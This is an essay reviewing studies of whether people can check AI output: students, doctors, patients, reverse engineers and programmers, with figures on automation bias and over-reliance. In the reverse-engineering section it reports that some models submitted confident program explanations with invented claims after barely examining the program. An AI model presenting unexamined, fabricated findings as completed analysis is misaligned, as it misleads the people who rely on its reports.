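No Python student fell into the last group, because GPT-4o got almost every problem right and there was little to correct. Verification was the main pattern for only 12 students across both courses, too few to say much about it separately.

Students who copied generally did better than students without AI on the assignment, but not on the exam. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found a similar split in 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese school pupils. Once pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores on closed-book monthly exams had fallen by 20%. Most of the losses were among about 80% of AI users, who behaved differently from the rest.

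The study randomized only access to the AI. Students chose how to use it, so the table doesn't establish that checking AI answers raises exam scores. Suppose half the students would score 8 and the other half 4, with or without the AI. The group without AI would then average 6. If the stronger students checked the AI's answers and the weaker ones copied them, the checkers would score 8 and the copiers 4. Compared with the group without AI, checking would seem to raise scores and copying to lower them, although neither had any effect.

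The definition of error correction adds to the problem. Students were in that group only if they answered correctly after the AI had given a wrong answer, so the group partly selects for people who could already do the work. Yi and colleagues therefore describe the links between patterns and scores as associations, not effects.

### Prior knowledge and the habit of checking

Stronger students checked more. Yi and colleagues divided students into three tiers by their scores on a quiz about the course's prerequisites. In game theory, each step up was associated with a 16-point rise in the chance that a student would mainly try first, check or correct, rather than copy or not use the AI. A step up in the ranking of the student's university was associated with a 17-point rise. Prior knowledge also predicted these habits in Python.

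These habits explain only part of the stronger students' advantage in the exam. When the researchers accounted for the pattern of use, the link between prior knowledge and exam scores shrank by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python. More of the advantage remained in game theory, as one would expect if students with better mathematics are simply better at game theory.

The randomised part of the experiment is the better test of whether AI widens the gap between strong and weak students. Access to the AI appeared to help stronger students more in all four estimates, but none was statistically significant. In game theory, the difference by prior knowledge was close to zero, at 0.03 exam points per tier. Knowledgeable students used the AI more critically, but the experiment did not establish that they gained more from having it.

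In the game theory assignment, checking also became less effective as problems got harder. GPT-4o was accurate on easy problems and much less accurate on medium ones. Students often replaced its wrong answers on easy problems, but did so far less often on medium and hard ones. Even on easy problems, most corrections matched a later, correct answer from the AI, so some students may have caught a mistake only because they asked again. On hard problems, students made almost no corrections without such an answer. One student changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice.

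Copying became more common as the assignment went on. In game theory, about a third of students took an answer from the AI on the first problem without seriously trying it themselves, and more than 80% did so on the last. The conditions encouraged this, since participants felt short of time and competed for bonuses that depended partly on their assignment scores and speed. A student with a week to prepare for an exam might check more of the AI's answers.

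Using the AI also made students less worried about wrong answers. Their concern fell more during the course than that of students without access, whether they had mainly copied from the AI or used it more critically. Worrying less was reasonable in Python, where GPT-4o made few mistakes, but riskier in game theory, where it made more. Newer models did better on the same game theory problems, so a student today would see fewer errors but also have fewer chances to learn that the AI can be wrong.

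### How much knowledge a check takes

The second premise of the argument from expertise, that checking an explanation requires the knowledge it was meant to supply, is too strong for the statistics learners if taken literally. Someone who has never heard of a standard error can look up the formula in a textbook and see that it differs from the chatbot's. But she has no reason to check that formula rather than any of the twenty other things the chatbot has told her.

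She could look up everything, but then she would be studying from the textbook and the chatbot would save her little. The evidence fits this weaker form of the premise well, in which a beginner can carry out many checks but can't tell which ones are worth doing. The time a learner spends checking is not entirely lost, though, because comparing answers with a textbook is also a way of studying statistics, while the tenant's checking only makes her more confident about her clause.

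A little knowledge may also help a lot with checking. None of Yi's students had studied the subject of their course, so those who checked more were drawing on related knowledge and on what they had learned in the previous hour. In game theory, for example, a pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching alone. When each of two players has three options, there are nine possible pairs, but a student who knows the definition can check a proposed equilibrium with four comparisons, two for each player. The payoffs and the proposed pair work as a certificate that a student can check with much less knowledge than an expert has, but not without knowing the definition.

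Li suggests to teachers that chatbots may not be suitable when students first meet a concept, but could be introduced later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This advice is based on the finding that errors hurt people with little prior knowledge most, although the experiment did not compare early use with late use. Li (2025), in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, also provides guidelines for assessing the effects on learners before anyone deploys such a system.

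Waiting has a drawback, because beginners often need explanations most and may have nobody else to ask. Knowing the basics also doesn't protect students who let the AI do their homework. High-achieving pupils had some of the largest losses in the data that Strömberg and colleagues analysed.

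## Doctors and patients reading wrong medical advice

The statistics learners reported only about 15% of their chatbot's errors, presumably in part because they did not yet know statistics. Doctors know medicine, so they are a better test of whether expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes. The main danger for them is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it in software that advises doctors.

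### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations that half the doctors received for three of the six cases.

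Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing who had received the faulty advice. They marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The error-free group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

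These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's recommendations were error-free. If those doctors did as well as the error-free group on the three cases without errors, their first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Each error would then have lowered their accuracy by about 29 percentage points. The 62% could include doctors who avoided the error because they never opened the recommendation, so it is not a detection rate.

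The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk on this research, describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted doctors, but the trial measured it against doctors who had error-free advice.

### How much experience helps radiologists

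*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors with different amounts of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

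| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right 2.3 times as often as the inexperienced ones, a difference of about 26 percentage points. They averaged more than 15 years' experience but still gave the wrong rating to more than half of these mammograms. Moderately experienced radiologists were right only 5 points more often than inexperienced ones. The very experienced group had five people, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

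The figures count only right ratings, so a radiologist who rejected the AI's category and then chose another wrong one would count as a failure. Radiologists may therefore have noticed the AI's errors somewhat more often than the last column suggests. The AI gave ratings without explanations, although the display included a heat map of the image. A written argument might have given the experts something to find fault with, or it might have persuaded more of them.

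An AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30%) would be unusually bad. If the error rate fell to 5% and the percentages in the table stayed the same, the very experienced group's overall lead over the inexperienced group would shrink from about 10 points to 4. Experience matters less to average accuracy when there are fewer errors to catch, but it matters just as much to a patient whose scan the AI gets wrong.

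Experts resisted false alarms much better in another experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without AI but 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

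An AI's omission is harder for a reader to check than a false alarm, because no mark shows the reader where to look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On cancer-free mammograms where the tool raised a false alarm, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

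Doctors can also read an image correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Radiologists looking at a suggested rating have no source to check it against. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave doctors an AI that cited its sources. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could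 change their own answer.

In the study, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In the 644 of 736 decisions where the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. In the 92 where the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%.

Doctors kept a correct answer against wrong AI advice much more often when they thought the AI's citations didn't support it. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. No passage can support a wrong answer, but one about the right disease or drug can look convincing without containing the fact that settles the question.

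These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations. A doctor who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Still, the result suggests that source passages do not always help as they did in the experiment with articles about threatened animals. In that experiment, the passage often stated the answer outright, whereas the doctors had to work out whether a general text applied to a particular patient.

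### Patients judging an answer

Patients usually lack both the knowledge to judge medical advice and a source they can interpret. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. They had GPT-3, now a very old model, also answer the questions. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of its ratings were "maybe" or worse.

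In one experiment, 96 lay readers judged answers from doctors and AI without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They therefore rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers, close to the learners' 15%, but the two figures are not quite comparable because some low-accuracy answers were merely doubtful, and accepting one was not always a mistake. Readers also said they were almost as likely to follow low-accuracy advice (3.85 on a five-point scale) as high-accuracy advice (4.00).

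Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effect of adding explanations to an AI's predictions. They asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, and others also saw a heat map, similar images or reasons written by a language model.

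Written reasons raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. The gain was 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone, and the loss was 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. In one case, the written reason for a wrong diagnosis of melanoma was that the two halves of a mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a lay reader can't tell how much weight to give it in a particular photograph.

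In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed many different skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the version of the study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, calls expertise a firewall. But without AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the lay people on their easier task, so the doctors' accuracy had much less room to fall.

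The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison for the doctors than the public is. The students followed the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. So experience probably helped the doctors, but by less than the gap between them and the public suggests.

Xu and colleagues also report that the most deferential people had been the least accurate before they saw the AI's suggestions. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that the people who could benefit most are often the most likely to be led astray. But part of the link between deference and low accuracy may come from the researchers' definition, which counted people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Someone bad at the task would often do that even while ignoring the AI.

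### Asking well and choosing well

Patients can get a bad result from an AI even when they haven't missed an error. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models from 2024 or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

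The models did very well when they received the whole scenario directly, but much of that ability was lost in conversation:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

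The drop between the first two rows is partly due to participants giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added more later. A participant may not know that a symptom matters, whereas a doctor would ask about it. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

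The second drop occurred because participants failed to pick the right suggestion. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant ended up naming one at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. The participants' final lists were right 38.7% of the time, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

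People without the models had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using them. In deciding where to seek care, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without them. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that would not help a patient who leaves out the key symptom unless the model also prompts for it.

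### Trust and time pressure

Someone who trusts an AI has less reason to look for its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up that trust with ten correct suggestions, but they had no comparison group that started without them, so how much the trust affected the results is unknown. The timing of an explanation may also matter. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, showing doctors the AI's written explanation before they had made their own diagnosis raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points.

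Doctors can also distrust correct advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that doctors judging a reasoning model's outputs trusted some wrong ones and distrusted some right ones. Its counts suggest that they distrusted about 33 of 100 wrong outputs and 37 of 215 right ones, so more than half of the outputs they distrusted were right. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know saw no significant difference.

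The effect of time pressure is harder to establish, because none of these experiments varied the time people had. Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, the registration of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, lists fatigue during long shifts and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness among the suspected causes of automation bias. But all the doctors had the same 75 minutes, or about 12 and a half per case, so the trial can't show what would have happened with five minutes per case.

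Checking takes doctors time. Mammogram readers in Chen's study took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

Doctors check AI output best when they already know what it should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctor had been in the room and could compare the note with what the patient said. Editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, and the review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot even then.

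### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

Doctors also misdiagnose patients without any help from AI, so the mistakes an AI causes have to be weighed against those it prevents. If accuracy rises by g points when the AI is right and falls by l points when it is wrong, using the AI raises average accuracy when the AI is right more often than

l / (g + l)

The experiments give rough values for both:

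| Participants | Rise when the AI was right | Fall when it was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, prediction alone (Xu and colleagues) | 8.6 | 14.6 | 63% |
| Lay people, written reasons (Xu and colleagues) | 13.4 | 21.1 | 61% |
| Dermatology doctors, cited answers (Chanda and colleagues) | 16.1 | 18.5 | 53% |

The AI was right 83.3% of the time for the lay people and 87.5% of the time for the doctors, so all three groups were more accurate overall with its help. Written reasons did more damage per AI error than a prediction alone, but they also helped more often. This calculation weights all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. Most of the lay people's gain came from recognising harmless moles.

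Correct advice can't raise a person's accuracy by more than their own error rate. A doctor who is already right 98% of the time can gain at most 2 points. If wrong advice still lowered her accuracy by 18.5 points, the AI would have to be right more than 90% of the time to avoid making her less accurate overall. The same AI may therefore help a less accurate doctor while making a more accurate one worse.

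Doctors often have a lot to gain from AI advice on difficult cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier study by the team that ran the trial with planted errors, looked at 60 doctors trained to use AI as they diagnosed cases. KAUST reports that accuracy improved by 27.5 percentage points, nearly twice the 14 points lost in the later trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. The two trials made different comparisons, so one figure can't safely be subtracted from the other, but even quite unreliable advice might leave some doctors better off than no advice.

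The balance of benefit and harm was clearer for pathologists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 477 of them, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. The AI was wrong in only 120. Even if every error had led a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis, there would have been about four corrections for each new mistake. Some of the 477 corrections may have come from seeing the same case a second time.

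Doctors using AI still rarely do better than the AI alone. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 studies that reached a similar conclusion.

In the dermatology experiment, the doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 mistakes but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the decisions where it was right. If they had accepted every answer, they would have scored 87.5% instead of 82.6%. However, the exam-style questions gave the AI all the relevant information in writing, whereas a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask about anything the patient has left out.

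## Reverse engineers using AI summaries of unfamiliar programs

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Security analysts do it to understand malware or to look for weaknesses in software whose source code is secret. A compiler discards the programmer's comments and most of the names when it turns source code into a runnable program. A decompiler can turn the program back into something like the programming language C, but with labels such as "sub_2609" and "v6" in place of meaningful names. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48 studies, describes the rest of the job as slow, manual and dependent on expertise in processors, compilers and operating systems.

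An analyst reading an AI's summary of a program can compare it with the program on the same screen, whereas a patient reading a diagnosis has little to check it against.

### Forty-eight people and two programs

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, February 2026) reported an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts. Participants classified themselves as novices or experts. The experts averaged about six years' experience and the novices two. Each person worked on two small programs and had AI help on one, chosen at random. They could read the programs in a standard decompiler but not run them. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the AI.

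Participants could right-click on a function, a block of code that does one job within a program, and ask for a summary, better names or a list of security flaws. They could also chat with the AI. They chose among five models, with GPT-4o as the default.

Each program protected a secret text, and the task was to explain how to get at it. One of the programs was a file manager that encrypts its users' files. The solution has three steps:

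1. Use a flaw in the "show" command to read a file in the administrator's folder. It contains a hash of the administrator's key, a short code calculated from the key.
2. Notice that the program derives each key from only two bytes, which leaves 65,536 possible keys.
3. Try them until one produces the same hash, then use it to decrypt the secret.

Two researchers scored each written explanation out of 8, with one point for each of seven facts and one for a fully correct solution. The study's main measure, the understanding rate, is this score divided by the minutes spent.

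### Novices gained and experts hardly did

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, or very roughly 25 minutes per point alone and 14 with help. Calculated from the unrounded rates, the increase was about 98%. Their rate with AI was not statistically different from that of experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

The experts' average rose slightly but not significantly with AI, although they made almost as many requests as the novices (728 compared with 789). With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. It also reports no direct test of whether novices gained more than experts. At least 20 of the 24 experts agreed that AI helped them understand functions faster, since 44 of the 48 participants did.

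The paper leaves it unclear whether novices understood more with AI or just finished sooner. It gives their average score without AI as 3.12, but its results table implies the same average for all novice sessions, with and without AI combined. If both figures are right, AI did not raise scores and the whole gain was speed. The first figure is more likely a mix-up, because the same passage gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 instead of 0.04.

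The rate has other weaknesses. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes gets the same rate as someone who earns 8 in 80, though only the second has solved the problem. Also, 5 of the 14 facts that earned points were names of standard algorithms, which the AI was good at supplying. A novice could copy a name from a summary and get the point without knowing what the algorithm does. One expert feared that novices with AI would get through many programs without really understanding them. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because it didn't include a later test without AI like the one Yi and colleagues gave their students.

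A smaller classroom study, *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025), found no clear benefit from AI. Undergraduates had three hours to work out the purpose of malware written for the test. It planted squirrel pictures and related material on a computer to incriminate its user in a fictional country that had outlawed any mention of small mammals. About 33% of students without AI solved it, compared with 31% of those with a small general-purpose coding model and 53% of those with a version trained further on this kind of code. With only 43 students in the analysis, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also left out 17 students who had done badly in earlier assignments, so the study provides little evidence about the weakest novices.

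### Standard algorithms and custom code

In their conference slides, Basque and colleagues show a function that shuffles bits in a loop and repeatedly adds the number 1640531527. Next to it, a one-line summary describes the function as decrypting a block of data with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. A novice could study the code for an hour without identifying the algorithm, but once she has the name, she can look up the published algorithm and compare it with the code.

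The comparison shows a small mistake in the summary: the code on the slide is XTEA, a successor to TEA that mixes in the key differently. The mistake didn't affect anyone's score in the experiment, because "TEA" earned the point. Someone who relied on the summary to write a decryption program would get gibberish and quickly notice the mistake.

The AI did well at naming functions that implemented standard algorithms because so much published code resembles them. It gave suitable names to 85% of these 13 functions, while people did so for 66%. On the other 37 functions, the AI scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

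The experts' times show the same divide. On four functions that implemented standard algorithms, experts with AI were about two and a half times as fast as experts without it (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places). On two custom functions, experts with AI took at least three times as long as those without it, and they returned to one of these functions up to 14 more times on average.

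The researchers think experts used the time they saved to work on the unusual parts of the program, which would explain why their overall rate barely moved. Experts may also have spent some of that time sorting out unhelpful answers. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the researchers works, says that checking and recovering from errors often cancels experts' gains. The researchers did not time checking separately, so nobody knows how large this effect was.

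### Names people wrote themselves

Analysts rename things and add comments and data types as they work. With AI, the average expert's file ended up with 84 of these annotations, compared with 54 without it, and the average novice's had 67, compared with 41. People who wrote more annotations by hand tended to score higher, but there was no such link for the number the AI wrote.

Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes the reader commit to a view of what the function does, and that an automatic name lets them skip this step. Understanding could also come first, since people find it easier to name a function they already understand.

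AI summaries seemed to help most when readers then renamed the function themselves, which happened 154 times. People who did this more often had higher understanding rates. Only two other sequences that began with an AI request were similarly linked to understanding rates, and both also ended with the person changing something. This is again a correlation, but a plausible reason is that to choose a name after reading a summary, a person has to look at the code and decide whether the summary fits.

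In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave eight questions about short functions to 40 people with some training in reverse engineering. For each function, each person was randomly assigned to see either plain labels or names and types predicted by a machine-learning tool. Overall, the predictions made no significant difference to accuracy or speed.

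On one question, nearly half of the participants who saw the tool's predicted names answered wrong, while almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly. The question was about a function that visits every item in a tree of data and calls a second function on each. Participants had to say which of its three inputs was the tree, which was the second function and which was extra information. In the plain version the inputs were named a1, a2 and a3, and one line read "a2(a3, a1)", so a2 had to be the function. The tool's names were plausible, but it had given the wrong input the label for a function.

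Every participant could still see the line with the call. Those who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input, while those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the names. Checking required reading one line, and the participants already knew enough to do it.

### Flaws that did not exist

In the main experiment, the AI did the most harm when people asked it to find security flaws. Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, but no such flaw existed. The AI had suggested to each of them that a different function contained the flaw, and they spent more than three times the average time on those functions. All three then submitted wrong solutions early.

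Basque and colleagues count these as three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That count includes only hallucinations that ended up in a participant's solution. People evidently caught some others, since one expert complained that the AI had reported another flaw that didn't exist. Participants used the flaw finder only 34 times, so if all three cases came from it, about 9% of its answers misled someone.

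A false report of a flaw is harder to reject than a false summary. The reader can confirm an overflow with one input that triggers it, but to rule one out she has to trace every way that data could reach that piece of memory. An input that crashes the program would be a good way to confirm the flaw, but participants couldn't have used one because they had no way to run the program.

Other misunderstandings were no more common with AI than without it. The researchers found such misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 explanations, 10 written with AI help and 10 without. According to EURECOM's summary, AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions, but in the paper that percentage covers every misunderstanding, including those of people working without AI.

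In the cost condition, errors that a person would have made anyway count both with and without the AI. If about a fifth of explanations contain a misunderstanding in each case, the comparison depends mainly on time. This assumes that the misunderstandings do similar damage, which may favor the AI, since only people using it reported something that did not exist.

### The best and worst users

The averages hide large differences between people. The researchers ranked all 48 participants by their understanding rate on the program where they had AI:

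| | Ten best | Ten worst |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 9 |
| Experts | 5 | 1 |
| Points per minute | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Requests to the AI | 29 | 37 |
| Requests per function | 1.71 | 3.43 |

Five novices kept up with the best experts, but nine were still near the bottom. The worst group's rate was half the average for novices without AI. Each of the nine also worked on a program without AI, but the paper doesn't report those results, so we can't tell whether AI held them back.

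The total number of requests did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the best users asked less often about the same function and less about long functions. Nine of the ten typically made all their requests about a function the first time they opened it. Asking early and moving on may be a good habit, or it may just be what quick readers do, since someone who has understood a function has no reason to ask about it again. Users with prior experience of using AI for this work asked less, but experience made no other measurable difference.

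### Why novices could benefit

The argument from expertise holds that only people who don't need an AI explanation can check it. The experts fit this argument fairly well, but the novices are a problem for it, because they needed the help most and seem to have gained the most from it.

One reason is that a reader can test a summary against the code. Suppose the AI labels a function as a decoder for Base64, a way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. A decoder has to turn those characters back into numbers, so the reader can look for the code that does this. The reader can also check whether the summary fits the rest of the program. If one function decrypts messages, another function should be passing it encrypted ones.

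The other reason is that working alone takes a novice so long. One novice wrote that AI made the work faster but could make mistakes, and that the time needed "might still be O(Time spent without LLM)". In this computer science notation, that means fixing the AI's mistakes could, at worst, take about as long as doing the job by hand. In the cost condition, the repair time r would equal T. A novice can accept that now and then if the AI saves her a lot of time on the other functions. But she has to notice the mistake first, and the three people with the imaginary overflow did not.

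These novices were better placed to check an AI explanation than the tenant with her lease. They had two years' experience on average and could read decompiled code, and the researchers had looked for people who had already used AI for this work. But they lacked the practice to recognise an algorithm quickly. A program's code largely determines what it does, whereas the meaning of "materially complied" in the tenant's lease depends on court decisions that the lease doesn't contain.

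The study also did not establish that novices checked the summaries. They may have accepted most summaries without checking, and most may have been right. If so, their gain is evidence against the argument's first premise, that nobody should rely on an unchecked explanation where mistakes matter, and we learn little from it about how much knowledge checking requires. One expert admitted to being less careful when using AI and missing important details as a result.

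### The same programs with newer models

The two programs had only 26 functions each and fewer than 500 lines of code, with nothing in them designed to confuse the reader. Real software is usually much larger. But the models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can do this job without a person.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested nine models working alone on both programs. On a seven-point version of the scale, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the ten best humans or better. They took about 11 minutes per program and were roughly four to seven times as fast as those humans. The models may have seen the source code in training, because it was already public.

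The other six models did much worse, and some of their failures would be easy to miss. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two serious attempts to examine the program, then submitted a full explanation that included invented claims.

With a good model, a novice checks a finished explanation instead of asking about one function at a time. Novices in the original experiment spent about 70 minutes on each program, across sessions with and without AI. If the AI takes 11 minutes, a novice could spend almost an hour checking its explanation before losing any time. An invented explanation might take only a few minutes to reject, if she opens the functions it mentions and finds that they do something else. Nobody has yet tested how well novices do this kind of checking.

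## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

The best measurements of checking time come from studies of programmers. Programmers check code rather than explanations, so the results apply only partly to explanations. They can run the code, but before accepting a change to a large program they also have to understand what it does and what else it affects, which requires the same slow reading as checking an explanation.

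### Sixteen developers on their own projects

The best-known measurement is now out of date because it used AI models from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

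Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

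The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, whereas by the developers' estimate it would have taken about 1 hour 36 minutes. They thought AI had sped them up even though they had recorded their time on every task. One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken both with and without AI. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

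Better work doesn't seem to explain the extra time. The projects had strict standards, other developers usually reviewed the changes, and first submissions looked similar in quality with and without AI.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 84 usable hours of screen recordings from 74 tasks, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for answers, reviewing them, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

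Checking alone therefore doesn't account for the slowdown, at least at the central estimate. If a task takes 100 minutes alone and 119 with AI, reviewing and cleaning up take about 11 minutes, or 9% of the longer time. If they had taken no time, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, and without the waiting as well, about 104. But the estimate is imprecise, and if the true slowdown was below about 10%, the review time would be enough to account for it. The 9% also probably understates the time spent checking, since the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and people test code partly to find out whether the AI got it right.

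The developers spent a lot of the time on output they then threw away. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI code. By the formula in *The Futzing Fraction*, someone with a 44% acceptance rate who keeps asking until an answer is good enough loses time if each round of asking and checking takes more than 44% as long as writing the code by hand. A developer who has known a program for five years can write a small change quickly, so even a short round can exceed that limit.

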